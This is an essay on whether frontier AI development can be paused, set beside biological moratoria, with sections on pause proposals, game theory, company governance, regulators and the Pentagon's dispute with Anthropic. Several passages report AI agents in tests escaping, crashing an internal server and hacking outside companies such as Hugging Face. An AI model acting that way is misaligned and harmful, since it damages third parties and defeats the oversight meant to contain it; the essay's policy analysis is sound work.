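Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject adjusting the rules as research proceeds, because they expect few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board likewise wants governments to agree on red lines well before mirror life is feasible, perhaps through a dedicated global forum. If the fears about mirror bacteria are right, the case for setting limits in advance is hard to answer, because a single escape could be enough to cause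 the harm.

Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China in particular, and to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that someone else is doing so. Anthropic gave up a unilateral commitment of this kind in 2026 because of its competitors, but this one would be easier to keep. As Adamala and colleagues point out, research on detection and treatment does not require a living mirror bacterium, so building one would not help a country protect itself against one built elsewhere.

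## Whether AI development can be halted across companies, as some biology was

Scientists lose little by promising not to make mirror life, but AI companies would lose more by stopping because they already sell their models. The companies argue that a long pause by one of them would achieve little if its rivals carried on. Since 2023, scientists, company employees, a US senator and the companies themselves have proposed ways to stop or slow AI development across all companies, but none has led to a shared halt.

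### From an immediate pause to the option of one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No leading developer paused, no government intervened, and Musk launched a competing company, xAI, within months.

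In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling later ones. This is a fair point about research on the models, but companies and governments could have used a six-month pause to work out how to check on one another's training, which did not require better models. By June 2026 Anthropic was warning that such checks had taken decades to build for other technologies, and that "we don't have that long".

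In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. Its signatories included Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. Lander's group had proposed a similar condition for heritable genome editing. The ban would leave companies free to train ordinary models, but the statement named nobody to decide which training run might produce a superintelligent one.

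According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June 2026. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. They warned that AI systems might design their own successors without human help, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. They wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

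Anthropic listed those questions without answering them, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found that the company gave few specifics. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Even if that condition is met, the commitment is soft, because the company only "expects" to keep it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A company near the front of a race could gain from freezing everyone's position, which is a reason to want someone else to write the terms, but it doesn't make Anthropic's list of requirements wrong.

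In late July about 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. According to a count reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, while xAI was absent.

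The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". The word "pace" helped unite them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, which could mean a delay of a month or twenty years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted the signatories to ask for the option to "stop" before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but thought that many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. If he is right, the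 statement is only weak evidence that people inside the companies would accept a halt, though it is good evidence that they are worried.

In a letter of 10 August 2026, Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for a halt. He described the employees' proposal as a "pause button" and quoted one promise from each company. Anthropic and Meta had already replaced the promises he quoted. The OpenAI quotation was his strongest because the company's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model was still in force, and three days earlier OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Even if all three companies had agreed, Google, xAI and every developer in China could have continued. Sanders warned that if the companies did not act, he and his colleagues in the Senate would.

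### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

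Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that a race driven by money makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself and why the company that is winning should set the speed. The objection applies more to the limits, which companies would negotiate among themselves, than to the evaluators, who would work for somebody else.

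On 30 November, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

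OpenAI wants to measure capability by *perplexity*, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He also published OpenAI's own scores, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. A METR employee considers perplexity a much better guide to capability than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using chips more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

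A developer can measure perplexity during the first phase of training, so a limit could stop training before the model was finished. But Pachocki's measure describes the model as it stands after that phase, and reinforcement learning can then make the model much better at hacking without changing the score. Developers would also have to test their models on the same text for the scores to be comparable.

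OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to a developer that doesn't. The limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and society is supposed to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In an earlier post, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI also wanted people around the world to set the bounds democratically, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a process for doing so.

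| Proposal | Trigger | What would stop | Who decides | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | None needed | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies, or governments if they refused | At least six months passing |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None needed | Development of superintelligence | Not named | Scientific consensus and public support |
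| Anthropic, June 2026 | Left open | Frontier development | Left open | Left open |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Left open | Nothing until the tools exist | Left open | Left open |
| Sanders, August 2026 | A "critical threshold" that he says AI has reached | AI development at three companies | The companies, then the Senate | Not stated |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | A series of capability thresholds, none yet set | Progress past each threshold | Not named | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

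The people who called for an immediate stop in 2023 did not run the leading laboratories. The heads of those laboratories signed statements in 2026 that set no date for any stop.

### A game with two developers

Most of these proposals start from the claim that a developer gains nothing by stopping alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In a simple example, developers A and B each choose whether to hold back or build, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the developer concerned.

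| | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding. A therefore does better by building whether or not B builds, and B can reason the same way. So both build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held.

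Suppose a government fines a developer that builds while the other holds. A fine of 0.5 leaves the lone builder with 3.5, which is still more than the 3 it would get by holding. At exactly 1 the developer is indifferent, and above 1 it does better to hold, provided that the other holds too. The fine doesn't change the choice of a developer that expects its rival to build, because it would still get 1 by holding and 2 by building. A fine above 1 can therefore keep both developers holding, but it gives neither a reason to stop first if both are already building.

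The choice then depends on how far each trusts the other. If the fine is *p* and A estimates the chance that B will hold as *q*, holding gives A an average of 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), and building gives (4 − *p*)*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding is better when *pq* is greater than 1. With a fine of 2, A has to be more than 50% sure that B will hold, and with a fine of 4, more than 25% sure. If inspectors miss half the violations, the expected fine is halved and A has to be twice as sure.

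This is a good reason for Anthropic's insistence on verification, which in the example makes the fine more likely and gives each developer reason to believe that the other has stopped. A government could rely less on trust by fining every developer that builds, even when both do. Any fine above 1 would then make holding the better choice in every case. This is roughly how a law differs from a pact between companies, and it is an argument for legislation in countries with several frontier developers. The US government can already act against companies in its territory. According to Nolan, its export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks in 2026. The US has no such power over a developer in China.

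The conclusion that everyone builds also depends on the invented payoffs. A developer that built alone and lost control of its model would suffer with everyone else. If that risk led its leaders to value building alone at 2.5 instead of 4, they would prefer to hold whenever the rival held, even without a fine. Some people who call the race deadly evidently still value winning it more highly than that, or doubt that anyone else will hold.

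The example also has only one round, whereas real developers can stop for a few weeks, watch what their rivals do and decide again. A short pause therefore sets a developer back much less than a permanent one, and it can show that the developer means what it says. Anthropic doesn't call a lone pause useless, but writes that it "accomplishes much less" because it changes who is in front without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. A long pause probably would change who is in front. The claim that it wouldn't start wider deliberation is harder to accept, since a leading company that stopped for six months and published its reasons would give governments a great deal to deliberate about.

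### Whether one developer's exit lowers the total risk

The game measures what developers gain, not whether the public is safer when one of them stops. On public safety, the companies' marginal-risk argument is that a careful developer's departure would leave AI development to careless ones.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, so the total risk is 3.9%. If one developer leaves and the others' risks stay the same, the total falls to 3.0%. It returns to 3.9% if each of the remaining three has a risk of about 1.33%, so the departure would increase the total risk only if it made each of them more than about a third more dangerous.

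If one company left the field, its customers, researchers and chips would go to its rivals, which might feel less pressure to match its precautions. Amodei founded Anthropic partly on this belief. In his November essay, he writes that when new employees tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If a company speeds up the field more than it improves its rivals' safety practices, its leaving would make the remaining developers safer, because they would have less reason to hurry.

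The case for staying is stronger for a developer that really is safer than the rest. If its own risk were 0.2% while the other three stayed at 1% each, the total with all four would be about 3.2%, and its departure would increase the total if the others' risk rose above roughly 1.07% each. A 7% increase is much more plausible than an increase of a third. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and the companies assess their own safety. Outside evaluators with real access could make such claims easier to check.

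Assuming that the developers' risks are independent is also generous to the case for one company stopping alone. If all four would fail together because they used the same flawed training method, the total risk would be 1% with four companies or with three, so one exit would not reduce it. A newcomer that took over the departing company's staff and chips would also cancel the benefit. Both possibilities favour a halt that covers everyone, but they don't support the stronger claim that companies often seem to make, that stopping alone would raise the danger. To support that claim, companies need evidence about how their rivals would respond, and they have published very little.

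### AI beside the biological cases

Biologists have kept to one shared pause and have so far avoided a few things they regard as unacceptable. The table compares the conditions.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Cloned or gene-edited children | Mirror life | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A handful of laboratories | Some fertility clinics and start-ups | No group known to be trying | A dozen or more companies, in several countries |
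| Funding | Mostly public grants | Mostly private | Public grants, which several funders now refuse | Investors and customers |
| Commercial value | Small at first, though two universities had applied for a patent | Small so far | Little that separate mirror molecules don't offer | Very large |
| Verification | No inspections, but scientists wanted to publish | Genetic tests, after a birth | Monitoring of suppliers, still only a suggestion | No agreed method |
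| Agreement on harm | Enough for a short delay | Very wide on cloning, weaker on editing | Wide | Disputed |
| End condition | A conference within months | Often none for cloning; ten years or more proposed for editing | Compelling evidence of safety | None agreed |

The best case for the analogy starts with how few organisations can train a leading model. Their training runs need large data centres, which are harder to hide than a bench in a biology laboratory. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks an agreement would at first need only the United States and China. The people best able to break a pause have also said publicly that it may become necessary, much as Boyer and Cohen signed the 1974 letter.

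Berg and his colleagues justified a delay by a danger they had only imagined, before any accident had happened. AI developers have better grounds for one because their companies have already had several accidents, including the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios. The biologists also faced competition. They were racing to publish, and a laboratory that kept to the pause risked losing a discovery to one that did not.

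The best case against the analogy with biology concerns money and secrecy. Axios attributes roughly 40% of the US stock market's value to expectations about AI. Investors would lose money if a halt lasted, whereas hardly anyone's savings depended on recombinant DNA in 1974. Biologists could turn to other experiments during that pause, but an AI company would still have to pay for its data centres, though it could use them to serve customers or do safety research.

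AI developers also have more to gain from secret work than molecular biologists did, because biologists got credit by publishing. An AI company could secretly train a model and use it internally to build the next one. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. If that pace depended on continued training, a developer that kept training in violation of a seven-month pause, the length of the biologists' pause, could end it nearly two doublings ahead of those that stopped.

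Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos, partly because the chips have so many other uses. This is compatible with Barnett's view that authorities could concentrate on large data centres, because inspectors might find the building and still not know whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Mowshowitz mentions that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly when a developer reports enough information. An inspector could therefore, in principle, rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. This would expose a false declaration but would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

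The 1974 pause also had clear limits, whereas a halt to "frontier AI development" would delay useful applications along with dangerous ones, because the same model does work on medicine, programming and weapons. People also disagree far more about the harm. Soares describes the experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90%. Others think the danger is much smaller than either group does. Delegates at Asilomar disagreed too, but they could settle on laboratory precautions without agreeing on a probability.

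Among the biological cases, mirror life looks most like the AI that Barnett fears, because in both the danger begins when someone creates it. But it is a poor guide to whether people will hold back, because nobody has to give up a product to avoid making it. Heritable genome editing may be a better warning. Scientists stayed fairly united in holding back while it had no commercial use, but start-ups began to test the limits once they saw a market. AI companies already had large markets before anyone proposed stopping them.

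The biological record therefore gives little support to an open-ended halt on AI, and more to a short, narrow one with a set date for deciding what comes next. In an AI version of the 1974 letter, the leading developers might agree to begin no new pretraining runs for three months, let outside evaluators confirm this, and meet before the three months ended to settle the conditions for starting again. Developers could bear such a pause, judging by 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their training for weeks without any promise from the other.

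Competing companies that agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, even if their reasons are good. Berg's group did not face this obstacle in 1974, when it needed only a journal willing to print its letter. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, named antitrust among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown. Amodei also writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

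## Who has the authority to say no

Even if governments let AI companies agree on a pause, somebody inside each company would have to order it. Many people have a say about dangerous models, but few can stop a company from training one. Some can only delay a model's release, which does little to stop it from attacking other systems during testing. Others can only advise, report or resign.

### Anthropic's executives, board and trust

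Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the final decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy. They review each Risk Report and make the "ultimate determination" about whether it is adequate and about any development or release that depends on it. In-house experts draft the report and other staff criticise it, but neither group can block a model. Anthropic doesn't specify who appoints the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

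The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. But when marginal risk is a major part of the case for going ahead, both must explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can refuse. This requirement would probably apply in a close race with a careless competitor, when the policy requires no delay and management is under the most competitive pressure to continue.

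The veto has gaps. Amodei and the officer approve the report that makes the marginal risk argument, so they apparently judge whether marginal risk plays a "major role". The reports cover models already in use, and the policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic would withdraw such a model if the trust refused. The board also need only consult the trust before changing the policy, so it could remove the veto.

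The trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, who may publish their disagreements. But the reviewers cannot delay anything. They have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic is still working towards having them finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

### OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, and the senior leaders who can veto a training run all work for the company. The main check on them is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 and later said it could delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved" (OpenAI, 2025).

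In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee needs no test result to act, so OpenAI could not avoid a halt by arguing that a model had not met the conditions for one, as a company usually can under a halt clause.

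The committee's authority over training is less clear. The memorandum calls for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including its processes for developing models. That could cover a decision to restart a risky training run. However, the Not For Private Gain campaign points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". The campaign also could not establish whether the committee played any part in the decisions that led to the hacking incident of July 2026.

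The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay and that its questions had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Outsiders do not know when or why the committee intervened, so they cannot tell whether it has ever stopped something OpenAI's executives badly wanted.

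On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rules out investors' profits, the most obvious bad reason for a release, but a director who believes that OpenAI is the best company to build such a system could still regard any delay as bad for humanity.

The committee's independence also depends on who sits on it. Kolter cannot serve on the company's board, but every other director of the nonprofit sat on it in September 2026, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who served only the nonprofit. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to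 its board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, expects him to strengthen the committee's work.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can question OpenAI and hold it to its commitments, but they cannot halt a model themselves, and the decision about a particular model stays with OpenAI. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but does not need consent. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the California office every quarter, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. Delaware News (2025) lists related commitments to Delaware, including the nonprofit's sole power to appoint the company's directors.

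OpenAI's committee has more power over releases than Anthropic's board and trust because it can act at any time and for any safety reason. Anthropic's board and trust have clearer authority over development, but only when the argument for continuing relies heavily on competitors.

### Reporting, refusing and resigning

Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer. The company promises to investigate, to protect employees who report from retaliation and to tell the board about any confirmed breach involving a serious safety risk. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports. Agreements not to criticise the company cannot prevent the people who sign them from raising safety concerns.

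These are good conditions for a whistleblower, but the channel is for reporting breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to train may have no breach to report, because the policy rarely requires a pause.

Employees who can stop a project may also misjudge whether they should. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

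An engineer can refuse to work on a project, but the company can usually give the work to someone else. Refusal is more effective when thousands of people join in, as Google's staff did over Project Maven, but even they could not prevent the 2026 Pentagon deal.

Other employees have left, including Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September 2026 after three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

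Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly confirmed some of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees worried more. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

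David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

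It is uncertain whether resigning helps. A researcher who resigns can speak more freely and deprives the company of their skills, but loses access to the internal reports. If the most worried people leave, those who remain may be readier to approve the next model. Neither company is known to have stopped a training run because somebody resigned.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company did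 not make it safe. Anthropic is right that internal models can still be unsafe, so a power that covers only releases, which is the clearest power OpenAI's committee has, leaves much of the danger in place.

### What regulators can stop

The European Commission has the strongest power of any regulator discussed here. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). American rules rely mostly on disclosure. The sources for the table are The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the state laws, and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*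 (2026) for the White House accord.

| Rule | Start | What developers must do or have agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
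| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

None of these duties requires a company to get an official's permission for a training run or lets an official end one. The accord is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to the December deadline, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. An auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own halt clause, but someone else would have to act on the finding.

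The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's law covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

California can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to leave their most demanding promises out of it. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the document the state can enforce, omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level.

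The Commission's power is much greater, but it is still power over the market. A company that faced losing its European customers might well change how it trains a model. It could also keep the model out of Europe, or use it only internally to build the next one. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, which would mean the Commission can regulate the product but not the experiment that caused the harm.

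The US government has other powers over AI companies. The export controls behind the suspension of two Anthropic models in 2026 are meant for keeping technology from foreign countries, not for judging whether a model is safe. In its dispute with Anthropic over military work, the government used its power as a customer to punish the company for refusing.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

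US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks without human control. The Pentagon knew this when it gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

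On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

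President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence, and formally made the designation on 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that month that the government had never before applied the designation to a domestic company.

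The Pentagon argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. In May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government added that Anthropic might withdraw its service at any time because of its "ideological" views.

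Anthropic's objection was largely about reliability. It did not think Claude could safely carry out lethal attacks by itself, and it argued that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance laws. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon, it cannot alter it, switch it off or see how the military uses it.

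The Pentagon was right that an army cannot call a supplier for permission during a battle. But it could have avoided that problem by buying from another company, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that there were many others. Forbidding a contractor to use Claude for unrelated work did not make military operations more reliable.

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply-chain risks. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The government's own conduct undermined its case. On 4 March, a day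 after the designation, Michael had told Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract, and several agencies later began working with Anthropic's Mythos model.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected the free speech and fair process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

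The two judges in the majority had suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could be sufficient grounds for the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. The remaining ground is distrust, which any supplier might incur by refusing the government.

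On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the broader measures, but the Pentagon can exclude the company from its own supply chain.

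Neither ruling gives a company the right to dictate how the military uses its product. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The courts disagree about whether the government may do more than stop buying from a company, which matters to any company considering a use ban. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

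Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act went further than the designation. Blacklisting penalizes a company for refusing to supply a system, but an order under the Act would force the company to supply it.

### The people affected

The people whom an AI system will rank, watch or refuse benefits rarely have a formal part in the decision to build it. Chappidi and Singh describe how an organisation may ask outsiders for their views, or outsiders may impose their views through resistance and collective action. The organisation can ignore the views it asked for, and the resistance in public records has mostly come after the system was in use.

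Kawakami and colleagues studied an earlier stage, using interviews and design exercises to examine how US public agencies decide whether to create or adopt AI tools. According to Chappidi and Singh's summary, pressure from external organisations was a critical influence on these decisions. Such pressure can work in either direction, since a vendor wants the agency to buy and a civil rights group may want it to refuse. People who depend on the agency for benefits usually lack the staff or lawyers to apply such pressure, and may first hear of the system when they are turned down.

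Some people have a veto. The EU's ban on fake intimate images depends on the consent of the person shown, and a union can negotiate limits on AI at work. These arrangements are practical because it is clear whose consent matters. A frontier model may affect almost everyone, and nobody would build one if each person could veto it.

People affected by such a model could realistically share in the decision only through representatives. The residents' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a partial precedent. The riskier experiments were on hold while it deliberated, but it could only advise the city council.
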